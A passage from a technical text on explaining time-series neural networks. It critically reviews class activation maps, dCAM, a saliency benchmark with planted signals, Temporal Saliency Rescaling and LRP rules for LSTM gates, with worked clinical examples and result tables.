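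Trained networks don't have equal weights. Routes with weights of opposite sign can cancel, and a ReLU can block a route for one patient but not for another. For random weights with mean zero, Luo and colleagues showed that the variance of the gradient is proportional to the number of routes, so a typical gradient at lag 4 would be about 1.7 times (√3) as large as one at lag 7. They also found that training widens the region of influence. In a network that labelled street scenes, the region grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, out of a receptive field of 505.

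The counts thus describe a network before training, and training can override them. An analyst can check how far it has overridden them by comparing the trained network's saliency map with the average map of many untrained copies with different random weights. Peaks that appear in both may come from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned about patients.

### What happens at the edges

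Inputs outside the receptive field cannot affect the output, but when the receptive field is longer than the series, padded zeros can. For example, if a network with a 61-step receptive field processes a 48-hour stay in hourly steps, its 13 oldest lags contain padded zeros. An attribution map cannot show the effect of these zeros because they don't correspond to any input cell.

If the analyst has standardised the data, zero padding gives the first layer the same input as 13 hours of average readings. The higher layers also pad with zeros, but real average readings would usually produce non-zero values there because the filters have bias terms. A network can therefore learn to recognise where a series begins, and an importance map of the measurements won't show this.

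Networks that average the top layer over time also have an edge effect at the end of the series. In the 27-route example, an hour in the middle of the stay influences 15 positions in the top layer through a total of 27 routes, while the final hour influences only one position through one route. With equal weights, the final hour would have 1/27 the saliency of a mid-stay hour, whereas the LSTM is biased towards recent inputs.

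### Class activation maps

Averaging the top layer does have a benefit, because it makes the output easy to divide among time steps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to find objects in photographs. Let A_k(t) be channel k of the last convolutional layer at time t, and w_k the weight that connects this channel's average to the score of one class. Leaving out the constant bias, the class score is

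S = Σ_k w_k · (1/T) Σ_t A_k(t) = (1/T) Σ_t M(t), where M(t) = Σ_k w_k A_k(t).

The values M(1) to M(T) form the *class activation map*, or CAM. Suppose two channels have weights 2 and −1 and take the values (0, 3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0) over four steps. The map is (−1, 6, 0, 0), and its average, 1.25, is the class score. *Few Labels are all you need* (2025) trains a classifier only to detect whether an appliance ran during a stretch of household electricity data, then uses the classifier's map to indicate when it ran.

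The division is exact for positions in the last layer, but each position summarises a stretch of the input. In a causal network with a receptive field of 15 steps, M(40) depends on hours 26 to 40. A peak at hour 40 may therefore reflect a drop in blood pressure at hour 30. With symmetric filters, the event could come before or after the peak.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that don't end in an average. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weight w_k with the average gradient of the class score y over all positions:

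α_k = (1/T) Σ_t ∂y/∂A_k(t), and the map is L(t) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(t)).

If the network ends in an average over time and one linear layer, the gradient is w_k/T at every step. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, with negative values removed.

A causal TCN often computes its output from the last step alone, as y = Σ_k v_k A_k(T) + b. The original CAM doesn't apply because it divides an average over time among the steps, and this network takes no such average. Grad-CAM still produces a map, but the map is misleading. The gradient for channel k is v_k at step T and zero everywhere else, so averaging it over time gives the channel the same weight, v_k/T, at every step. Apart from scale and the bias b, the map then shows the score the network would have given at each hour if the stay had ended there, with negative values set to zero.

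For a patient who had a crisis at hour 15 and recovered, this map might peak at hour 20. But with a receptive field of 15 steps, no input before hour 34 can affect the prediction at hour 48.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace this kind of error to averaging the gradients. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position, then sums over channels. They prove that, at the last convolutional layer of a network with one final linear layer, the resulting values are the terms in the sum that gives the class score.

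For a TCN that takes its prediction from the last time step, HiResCAM gives a single spike at hour 48. This is correct but uninformative, because it shows only where the network takes its prediction from. To find out which of the last 15 hours mattered, an analyst has to apply HiResCAM to an earlier layer, where the proof no longer holds, or use a method that scores the inputs themselves.

### Networks that score each time step

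Some newer classifiers compute evidence for each time step as part of the prediction. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) is a small network of dilated filters based on the earlier MILLET design (Early et al., 2024). For each class, it multiplies a class score at every step by an attention weight between 0 and 1, then averages only the highest products. Averaging the top 10% of steps instead of all of them raised the localisation score described below from 0.722 to 0.755, though in single training runs.

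Rehman and Mondal tested the network on WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 series with 1,008 steps each and a planted signal for every class. The localisation score, NDCG@n, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how high the planted steps rank in the map.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net | 41,324 | 93.1% | 0.765 |
| MILLET, same training | 423,707 | 88.8% | 0.681 |
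| MILLET, longer training (published result) | about 424,000 | 92.4% | 0.674 |

SEA-Net's accuracy advantage over MILLET nearly disappears when MILLET trains for longer, but its localisation advantage remains. On 85 real datasets from the UCR archive, SEA-Net's average accuracy was 81.0%, and MILLET's was 82.7% with the same training. These datasets have no marked signals, so the evidence for better localisation comes only from WebTraffic, which Rehman and Mondal also used to design SEA-Net.

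SEA-Net's score for a step can depend on measurements 330 steps away. Its widest filters span 23 steps before dilation, and four of its blocks are enough for a receptive field of 661 steps. SEA-Net accepts only one variable, so it can't show which of several variables mattered.

### Recovering the variable

Class activation maps (CAMs) also don't show which input variables mattered, because the feature maps A_k(t) are computed after the first layer has mixed the variables. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two badminton strokes recorded as six variables, where the CAM marks the same time window in all six.

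Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses the gradient multiplied by the input alongside Grad-CAM to compare electrodes. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) adds a time term and a variable term to Grad-CAM itself. Other solutions change the network instead.

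The simplest change is to slide each filter along one variable at a time, so that the last layer keeps a separate row for each variable. Boniol and colleagues call the resulting map cCAM. But the filters never combine variables, so the network can't learn, for example, that falling blood pressure matters only when the heart rate rises.

MTEX-CNN (Assaf and colleagues, 2019) first filters each variable separately, then applies filters that combine the variables. Grad-CAM on the first stage maps which variables matter, and on the second stage it maps which times matter. Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *XCM* that the second stage loses timing information because it receives only processed features. Their network, XCM, runs both kinds of filter side by side on the original table, with padding so that neither map has to be stretched to the input's length.

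Fauvel and colleagues compared XCM and MTEX-CNN on 20 artificial series with two variables and 100 steps. In half of them, the first variable contained a square wave between steps 60 and 80. Both networks classified all ten test series correctly. In the example series, the intersection over union between the time map and the true window was 0.65 for XCM and 0.40 for MTEX-CNN.

This is a small test, and both networks' maps also had periodic high scores for the second variable, which was the same in both classes. Fauvel and colleagues dismiss these scores as irrelevant because they are uniform, but a user who didn't already know which variable mattered might take them seriously. They also call Grad-CAM's explanations faithful, yet XCM applies Grad-CAM to early layers, where it is not equivalent to CAM.

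XCM had the best average rank in their comparison on 30 public datasets, 2.3 against 7.2 for MTEX-CNN. However, Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) could not reproduce the reported performance of either network. Their own network, *ProtoTSNet*, gives each of about 32 parallel encoders a random subset of the variables and then mixes the results. The mixing weights indicate which variables the network relied on.

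Boniol and colleagues' dCAM lets every filter see all the variables and recovers their separate roles by changing their order:

1. It copies the series into D rows, one for each of the D variables, and rotates the order of the variables by one place from row to row. Each filter covers a whole row.
2. The trained network processes many random reorderings of the variables, 100 in the experiments, and produces a CAM for each row.
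3. For each variable and time step, dCAM averages the activation separately for each place the variable occupied in a row.
4. If the average hardly changes with the variable's place, the variable probably doesn't matter at that time. The final score is the variance across places multiplied by the overall activation at that step.

They tested it on two kinds of planted signal. In the first, one class contained an added pattern in two of the variables. In the second, both classes contained such patterns, but the patterns occurred at the same time in only one class. The table gives the results for ten variables, with patterns taken from a dataset of star brightness. The map score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

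| Network and map | Added pattern: accuracy; map | Simultaneous patterns: accuracy; map |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CAM | 95%; 0.07 | 71%; 0.03 |
| ResNet with separate variables, cCAM | 100%; 0.92 | 53%; 0.03 |
| MTEX-CNN, Grad-CAM | 99%; 0.40 | 58%; 0.15 |
| ResNet with reordered variables, dCAM | 100%; 0.38 | 100%; 0.43 |
| Random scores | –; 0.02 | –; 0.02 |

Separate filters give by far the best map when the classes differ within single variables. When the classes differ in how variables relate to each other, only the dCAM network solves the task, and only its map is much use. The low cCAM score in that column is little evidence about the mapping method itself, because the network classifies no better than chance and so has learned no signal for the map to show.

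dCAM also fails once its network does. With 100 variables and simultaneous patterns, the same network's accuracy fell to 56% and its map score to 0.004, against 0.002 for random scores. Boniol and colleagues suggest a warning sign for real data, where nobody knows the true signal: if the network misclassifies many of the reordered copies, the map is probably poor. A high share of correct classifications doesn't guarantee a good one.

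With the reordering, ResNet averaged 79.3% accuracy on 23 public datasets, compared with 76.6% without it. But it requires training a new network whose computation grows with the square of the number of variables. Like XCM, it can't explain a TCN that a hospital already uses.

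## Why importance maps find the right moment but the wrong variable

Class activation maps can't tell the variables apart because they score a layer that has already mixed them. A gradient map scores every input cell separately, so it could in principle distinguish the variables, but it often marks the right time step and gives nearly every variable at that step a high score. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) documented this by testing ten attribution methods on four architectures, using data with planted signals.

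### The benchmark

Each series has 50 time steps and 50 variables, or 2,500 input cells. The background comes from one of seven random processes, ranging from independent Gaussian noise to noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, where each value depends on the previous ones. In most layouts, the signal is plus or minus 1 in a block of cells, as in the earlier box experiments. In two "positional" layouts, the class depends on where the block lies. Ten layouts and seven processes give 70 datasets. The benchmark also includes images of handwritten digits, with one image axis treated as time.

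The table uses the block sizes from a 2021 rerun by Ismail and colleagues. Its last three columns give the share of importance that would fall inside the block for three hypothetical maps: one with random scores, one that marks all variables equally at the right steps, and one that marks the right variables equally at all steps.

| Layout | Block (steps × variables) | Random scores | Right steps only | Right variables only |
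|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box | 30 × 30 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Small Middle Box | 15 × 15 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rare Time | 6 × 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Rare Feature | 40 × 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Positional (two layouts) | 20 × 20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first four layouts also have a moving version, in which the block lies in a different place in each series.

The architectures were an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a TCN and a transformer. Six of the ten attribution methods work backwards through the network: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP. Three others replace or shuffle inputs, and the last estimates Shapley values by sampling. The reported results cover only networks with more than 95% accuracy, which excludes maps from networks that never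 learned the task.

To score a map, Ismail and colleagues selected the highest-ranked cells until they held a given percentage of the map's total importance. They replaced the selected cells with new draws from the background process and measured the model's accuracy again, repeating this for percentages from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. *Precision* is the share of the selected importance that lies inside the block. *Recall* is the share of the block's importance that the selected cells hold, so it can be high even when the selection misses many of the block's cells. If a block has two cells with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, selecting only the first gives a recall of 0.9.

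Replacing values with new draws from the background disturbs the network less than replacing them with zeros, but it can still produce inputs outside the training distribution. The training data contain no half-erased blocks, and in an autoregressive series a new value may not fit its neighbours.

### What the maps got right and wrong

Importance maps scored better at identifying time steps than variables. For variables, recall was very high and precision very low, because the maps marked most variables at an important time step whether or not they carried the signal. The network's architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. For the LSTM, removing the cells that a map ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing cells in random order.

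In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was not a sign of a good map.

The 2021 rerun measured the effect of architecture. The table shows average precision over the ten layouts, minus the precision of random scores, for networks with ordinary training.

| Method | LSTM | LSTM, input-cell attention | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
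| Gradient | −0.113 | 0.060 | 0.106 | −0.054 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.110 | 0.040 | 0.088 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.083 | 0.188 | 0.233 | 0.061 |
| DeepSHAP | −0.098 | 0.214 | 0.263 | −0.014 |

No method works well for the LSTM, but the choice of method matters a good deal for the TCN. The 2020 paper's summary of "no clear distinction" between methods rather understates this difference.

The LSTM's maps are also wrong in a different way. On the Middle Box, its gradient map scored 0.280 below random, placing only about 0.08 of the importance inside the box, compared with about 0.36 for random scores. The map must therefore concentrate importance outside the box, most likely on the steps after it, as vanishing saliency would predict. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (Ismail, 2022) makes the same distinction between recurrent networks, which lose early inputs, and TCNs and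 transformers, which confuse time with variables.

The two rare layouts are the cleanest test of that confusion. They are mirror images with the same number of planted cells, so a map that was equally good at finding steps and variables should score about the same on both. The TCN's maps did not. These are again scores above random from the rerun:

| Layout | Gradient | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rare Time, fixed block | 0.184 | 0.352 |
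| Rare Time, moving block | 0.142 | 0.275 |
| Rare Feature, fixed block | 0.058 | 0.286 |
| Rare Feature, moving block | −0.003 | 0.122 |

The gradient map did no better than chance at picking out 6 variables that changed from series to series. The LSTM with input-cell attention shows the same pattern, with gradient scores of 0.144 on the moving Rare Time layout and −0.002 on the moving Rare Feature layout. The TCN was not especially good at finding time steps either, since a map with perfect timing and no information about variables would score 0.70 above random on Rare Time.

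The 2020 paper also tested an ordinary image network, which slides its filters along both axes, on the same data. Its gradient maps separated the planted variables from the others, while the TCN's did not. The paper also unrolled each digit image into one variable with 784 steps, two variables with 392 steps or 28 variables with 28 steps. The TCN's maps were clear for one variable but harder to interpret for two or 28. These comparisons rest mostly on example maps, but they suggest that the problem comes from how a network takes in the variables.

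Ismail and colleagues warn against treating every series as an image, since this often lowers accuracy. Joining the variables end to end may lower it less. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* that this worked as well as using multivariate classifiers directly.

### A partial explanation from the chain rule

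*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) calls the exact mathematical mechanism an open question, and its published NeurIPS reviews list the missing theory among its weaknesses. Later work has mostly measured the confusion or tried to avoid it. The chain rule explains part of it, but the argument below is inferred from the architectures and is not a result from the paper.

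An LSTM first turns the measurements at step t into weighted sums, one for each row k of its input matrices. Let δ_k(t) be the derivative of the output y with respect to the k-th sum. Then

∂y/∂x(i,t) = Σ_k W(k,i) · δ_k(t).

The backward signals δ_k(t) depend on the time step and the patient, but they are the same for every variable. The variables' gradients therefore differ only through the weights W(k,i), which after training are the same for all steps and patients. In a TCN, the sum also runs over the few positions that each filter covers, but the backward signals are still the same for every variable at a given step. A standard transformer also begins with a fixed matrix of this kind.

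Suppose a network has a single channel, with a weight of 0.6 for heart rate and 0.5 for blood pressure. If the backward signal is 2 at hour 30 and 0.1 at hour 10, the gradients for heart rate and blood pressure are 1.2 and 1.0 at hour 30, and 0.06 and 0.05 at hour 10. Hour 30 stands out, but heart rate scores 20% higher than blood pressure at both hours, even if only blood pressure changed at hour 30.

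With many channels, the mix of signals varies between time steps, so the ranking of the variables can vary too. A good map is still possible, but ordinary training rewards correct classification, and a network can classify well while remaining sensitive to variables that carry only noise. A gradient map that shows this sensitivity describes the network accurately, even though it doesn't match the planted signal.

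This account fits the rare layouts. When the same 6 variables matter in every series, training can shrink the weights of the other 44, and the gradient then scores slightly above chance. No fixed set of weights can single out variables that change from series to series. The saliency guided training described earlier raised the TCN's gradient score from 0.058 to 0.244 on the fixed Rare Feature layout, but only from −0.003 to 0.004 on the moving one.

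This explanation also fits the comparison with images. A filter that slides along the variable axis produces separate sums for different variables, so each variable gets its own backward signal. With a single variable, there is no other variable at the same time step to confuse it with.

Methods that replace inputs don't use backward signals, yet they had similar trouble. For a small change, the effect on the output is roughly the gradient times the difference between the value and its replacement, so it depends on the same first-layer weights. However, in Gaussian noise, cells inside the block have an average absolute value of 1.17, compared with 0.80 outside it, so multiplying the gradient by the input slightly favours the planted cells. This may be why Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP do better than the plain gradient on the TCN.

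Gradient-based methods can also assign importance to the wrong variable for a reason unrelated to mixing, which is that gradients also reflect input changes that never occur in real data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) constructs a model in which one variable has no effect on the output for any realistic input. All four gradient-based methods tested still gave that variable a non-zero score.

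If early mixing is the problem, delaying it should help. The cCAM results described earlier support this for signals within single variables. Madiraju and Karimabadi (2020), in *Instance Explainable Temporal Network For Multivariate Timeseries*, run one shared TCN over each variable separately, then combine the variables through attention and a learned gate that weights each variable for each class. They tested it on simulated gravitational orbits, using eight coordinates over 2,000 steps. In one class, all eight coordinates came from a four-body system, while in the other, the first four came from a two-body system instead.

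For the two-body class, the gate gave the highest weights to two of the four coordinates that distinguished it, and the network misclassified only one test series. These results are encouraging, but the training set had just 183 series, and the study didn't compare the gate with saliency maps or with a TCN that mixes the variables from the start.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Ismail and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the network as it is. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) takes any attribution method and scores time and variables in separate stages:

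1. Compute the ordinary map R(x).
2. For each step t, set all variables at that step to zero and compute the map again. The step's time score is the sum of the absolute changes over the whole map.
3. Keep only the steps whose time score exceeds a threshold α.
4. At each kept step, set one variable to zero, compute the map again and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the variable score. At the other steps, the variable score is zero.
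5. Multiply the time score by the variable score.

This description follows the paper's text, but the printed algorithm differs. Its formula in step 4 sets variable i to zero at *every* time step, although the words beside it are "at time t". If the formula is right, a variable has the same score at every kept step, and the final map is a time profile multiplied by a variable profile. For a patient whose heart rate mattered at hour 10 and whose blood pressure mattered at hour 40, such a map would also mark blood pressure at hour 10 and heart rate at hour 40.

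The benchmark would not reveal this error because each planted block is a rectangle, which a time profile multiplied by a variable profile reproduces exactly. The version described in the text is probably the intended one, since the paper separately presents a faster variant that masks each variable over all time steps.

The full version requires a lot of computation. By the paper's formula, it computes T + T(1 − α)N maps, which is 2,550 for T = N = 50 and α = 0, compared with one for the original method. The faster variant computes T + N maps, or 100. If each map uses Integrated Gradients with 50 gradient evaluations, the full version takes 127,500 evaluations to explain a single series.

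Raising α saves time, but choosing a value is awkward because α has two meanings. In the running-time formula, it is the fraction of steps to skip, but the algorithm compares it with a raw sum of changes, whose size depends on the attribution method. One NeurIPS reviewer also complained that the paper gives no guidance on the threshold.

On the TCN, TSR with the plain gradient outperformed the standard methods in the comparison. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve.

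| Method | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.335 |

These gains are real but modest, and the comparison doesn't include random scores. On the Middle Box, the block fills 36% of the cells, so random scores would have a precision of about 0.36 at every cut-off. Unless the paper's method of computing the areas lowers all the scores, the plain gradient was no better than chance there, and TSR was only slightly better.

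In a linear network, TSR can make a time step stand out more, but it can't change the relative scores of the variables within that step. With a plain gradient map, every TSR score is zero, because the gradient is constant and masking never changes it. With Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline, each cell's score is its weight times its value, and masking a cell removes only that score. TSR then multiplies each cell's score by the total for its time step. If two variables score 3 and 1 at one step and 0.5 each at another, TSR gives 12 and 4 at the first step and 0.5 each at the second. The ratio between the variables at the first step is still 3 to 1.

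In a linear network, TSR sharpens the map's timing, which was already more accurate than its ranking of variables, but leaves that ranking unchanged at each time step. Any improvement in the ranking has to come from the network's nonlinear parts.

### Later tests of the rescaling

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2024) tested TSR on real data for electricity use, road traffic and deaths in intensive care, using newer models that included the recurrent SegRNN and the convolutional MICN. It ranked 11 methods by two deletion tests, one that removes the highest-ranked cells and one that removes everything else. TSR with Integrated Gradients came fourth, third and fifth on the three datasets, while Integrated Gradients alone came sixth, fourth and eighth. Simple ablation, which replaces one cell at a time and records the change in the output, came second on all three.

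TSR took between 176 and 1,002 minutes, depending on the model, while ablation took less than 7. On the intensive-care data, TSR scored best when the top cells were removed and worst when only those cells were kept, so its good average rank obscures a conflict between the two tests.

Islam and Fox's method, WinTSR, keeps the multiplication but measures changes in the output instead of the map. It is essentially ablation multiplied by a time score, so comparing it with ablation shows what the time score adds. For SegRNN on the electricity data, the time score raised the removal score from 11.0 to 12.7 (higher is better) and lowered the score for keeping only the top cells from 13.4 to 12.1 (lower is better). On the intensive-care data, it barely changed the removal score, from 0.51 to 0.52, and made the other score slightly worse. WinTSR ranked first on every dataset, but it masks inputs with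 random normal values, as the tests do, which may favour it. Because the data have no planted signal, the tests also can't show whether any method found the right variable.

Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) used planted blocks again in *XTSC-Bench*, generating 60 multivariate and 60 univariate datasets by the 2020 method. They trained an LSTM and a convolutional network on each, kept the networks with over 90% accuracy, and applied four attribution methods with and without TSR. Without TSR, the methods were slightly better at ranking the planted cells highest. The share of total importance inside the block rose with TSR in some cases and fell in others. All the methods located the signal less well in multivariate than in univariate data.

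This is the most direct evidence against TSR as a general remedy, though the test was hard. Two of the four methods were SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which TSR had not clearly improved in the 2020 paper. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so its map changes somewhat even when the masked step is irrelevant. Höllig and colleagues also averaged results over both architectures, and better time scores can help little when an LSTM's early gradients have faded.

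The benchmark generates each variable independently, so it never tests maps on the overlapping variables common in real data. Time order also hardly matters. In the fixed layouts with Gaussian noise, shuffling the time steps the same way for every series would leave the classification task unchanged. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the confusion of time and variable came more from how the researchers built the data than from the attribution methods. Serramazza and colleagues likewise judged the popular synthetic datasets in their own study unsuitable for time series analysis.

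Studies are hard to compare because each one builds its own data with planted signals from scratch, as Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth*. His software package generates such data in a standard form and records where the signal lies.

Even a map that marked the right variables would not show how its cells depend on one another. *EXCODER* (2026) objects that TSR scores time points individually, which may hide dependencies within a stretch of the series, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) similarly criticizes TSR's flat table of scores. If a network responds to falling blood pressure followed by a rising heart rate, TSR can at best mark both stretches as important, without showing that the response depends on both changes occurring in that order.

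## Passing relevance back through LSTM gates

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It divides a network's output among the input cells, whereas a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each cell. LRP suits networks built from weighted sums, but an LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and researchers have proposed conflicting rules for how much relevance a gate should receive.

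### Sharing out a weighted sum

LRP starts by setting the output's *relevance* to the classifier's score before the final logistic function, for example 2.0. Each layer passes its relevance to the layer below without changing the total, so the relevances of the 816 input cells in the hospital example should also add up to 2.0. Cells with positive relevance raised the score, and cells with negative relevance lowered it.

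The usual way to divide a weighted sum is the *epsilon rule*. Suppose unit j computes z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j and has relevance R_j. Input i then receives

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · R_j.

If we ignore the small number ε, each input's share of the relevance is proportional to its contribution to the sum. If heart rate contributes 3 and blood pressure contributes −1 to a sum of 2, and the unit's relevance is 2.0, heart rate receives 3.0 and blood pressure −1.0. Activation functions such as tanh and ReLU pass relevance on unchanged.

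The term ε prevents division by almost zero. Contributions of 5.0 and −4.9 add up to only 0.1, so without ε a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 50 and −49. With ε = 0.1 the shares are 25 and −24.5, and half of the relevance is lost. The bias b_j also receives a share, which is not passed back any further. Total relevance is therefore conserved exactly only if ε is zero and the network has no biases.

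In a TCN with ReLU activations, this rule with ε = 0 gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) stress in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that the two methods differ in an LSTM because of its gates and tanh functions.

### Four rules for a gate

An LSTM multiplies its input gate by a candidate value, or *signal*. If the gate is 0.8 and the signal is 0.5, the product is 0.4. The product would be zero if either were zero, so there is no obvious way to divide the relevance between them. The division matters because the gate and the signal have separate weights, so relevance passed to the gate may reach different measurements from relevance passed to the signal.

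In their chapter on interpreting LSTMs, Arras and colleagues compare four rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. In the table, g is the gate, s is the signal and R is the relevance of their product. The last two columns give the gate's and the signal's shares, in that order, assuming that R equals the product.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | g = 0.8, s = 0.5 | g = 0.8, s = −0.5 |
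|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | R | 0; 0.40 | 0; −0.40 |
| Proportional | R · g/(g + s) | R · s/(g + s) | 0.25; 0.15 | −1.07; 0.67 |
| Absolute value | as above, ignoring the signs of g and s | as above, ignoring the signs of g and s | 0.25; 0.15 | −0.25; −0.15 |
| Half each | R/2 | R/2 | 0.20; 0.20 | −0.20; −0.20 |

Arras and colleagues proposed the first rule in 2017 for sentiment analysis. Ding and colleagues proposed the proportional rule in the same year for machine translation. The last column shows a defect in the proportional rule, because the signal receives a positive score even though it lowered the output.

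One reason to give the gate nothing is its purpose, which is to control how much information passes rather than to be information. Arras and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Let u and v be the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal. They model the relevance of the product as

R(u, v) = σ(u) · tanh(v) · k,

where k is a constant. A first-order Taylor expansion starts from a reference point and adds one term for each quantity that differs from it. If these terms are to account for all of R, then R must be zero at the reference point. The logistic function σ is never zero, so v must be zero there. The nearest such point leaves u where it is and moves only v. The gate's term is then zero, and the signal's term is σ(u) · v · k.

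The signal's term is only approximate because it contains v where the model has tanh(v). The two are close for small v, but at v = 3 the term is about three times too large. Replacing tanh with a ReLU, or removing it, makes the division exact. If the signal also passes through a logistic function, the product is never zero, so the argument doesn't apply.

A more basic weakness is that the argument depends on its reference point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a method with an implicit baseline, and here that baseline is a zero signal with the gate unchanged. The gate receives no relevance because this comparison holds it fixed, but it would receive some if the open gate were compared with a closed one.

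### When the gate is the reason

The same chapter describes a case in which assigning no relevance to the gate misses a cause. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict an agent's total reward in a simple game. The agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The network learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open the input gate for later coins.

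When all relevance went to the signal, the coins received relevance but the moneybag received none. The proportional and half-each rules gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although a little stayed trapped in the network. The evidence consists of example games, and the simplified LSTM had no forget or output gates. Even so, one clear case shows that an event with zero relevance may have been essential to the prediction.

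A clinical network could easily work the same way. If the record of a new drug at hour 5 makes the network give more weight to low blood pressure at hour 30, the all-to-signal rule may assign relevance only to the blood pressure.

### One memory update by hand

Suppose the forget gate is 0.9, the old memory 1.0, the input gate 0.8 and the candidate 0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.3. If the network's output is this memory, the memory's relevance is 1.3. The epsilon rule with ε = 0 splits that relevance into 0.9 for the forget gate × old memory term and 0.4 for the input gate × candidate term. The all-to-signal rule then assigns the 0.9 to the old memory and the 0.4 to the candidate.

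Suppose the old memory of 1.0 was the sum of 0.6 from further back and 0.4 from the candidate at the previous step. Its relevance of 0.9 divides in the same proportions, so 0.54 goes further back and 0.36 goes to the earlier candidate. Both candidates added 0.4 to the memory, but the earlier one receives less relevance because the forget gate has since removed a tenth of its contribution. Relevance therefore fades with the product of the forget gates, as the gradient does.

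The derivative of the new memory with respect to the current candidate is 0.8 whatever the candidate's value, but the candidate's relevance depends on that value. It would fall from 0.4 to 0.04 if the candidate were 0.05 instead of 0.5. The gradient also accounts for how the measurements affect the gates, which the all-to-signal rule leaves out.

A saturated tanh shrinks the gradient but passes relevance back unchanged. Saturation therefore does not make LRP relevance fade, although forgetting still does.

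In a full LSTM, the candidate depends on both the previous hidden state and the new measurements, so its relevance is divided again between them. Shares can become very large when contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. If the past contributes 0.90 and the present −0.88, the memory is 0.02, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 45 and −44.

Arras and colleagues avoid this by redesigning the LSTM. They fix the forget gate at one and keep the candidate positive, so the values in memory can only increase. The candidate receives only the current measurements, and the gates receive only earlier outputs of the memory. This makes the division of relevance cleaner, but the analyst has to train a new network, which may need more memory entries to perform as well as a standard LSTM.

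Relevance can also grow as it moves back in time if the rules don't keep the total constant. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) shows this on an artificial series of 100 steps in which step 80 carries the signal. Step 80 received far more relevance than any other step when the shares were normalised, but relevance exploded at the early steps when they weren't.

### Tests on arithmetic and text

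Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence so that they could compare methods against a known answer. Each time step contained a number in one of two columns. The two numbers to be added or subtracted were in the first column, and all the others were in the second. The LSTMs had a single memory entry, and the test sequences had 13 or 14 steps. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task, and all of them learned it almost perfectly.

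They also tested a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy. In the table, the arithmetic columns give the share of absolute relevance that fell on the two correct steps. The review columns scale the change in accuracy so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words chosen by occlusion scores 100. Occlusion here scores a word by how much removing it changes the class probability. "Words for" results come from deleting the words that most supported the true class in correctly classified sentences, and "words against" results come from deleting those that most opposed it in misclassified ones.

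| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Words for | Words against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 100% | 99% | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 18% | 15% | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute value | 18% | 15% | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | 54% | 42% | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 100% | 98% | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion (change in score) | 100% | 25% | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100% | 49% | 92 | 36 |

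The all-to-signal rule is clearly the best of the four LRP rules. The proportional and absolute-value rules put hardly more relevance on the correct two steps than the 15% or so they would get if relevance were spread evenly over all the steps. In the subtraction task, the all-to-signal scores also had the right signs, with a correlation of 0.985 with the first number and −0.993 with the second.

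Gradient × input also passed both arithmetic tests, so they don't show that LRP is better. LRP did do better in the review experiment, but that experiment's scale sets occlusion at 100 because deleting words is nearly what occlusion does. LRP scored close to 100 in the first deletion test using one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for every word.

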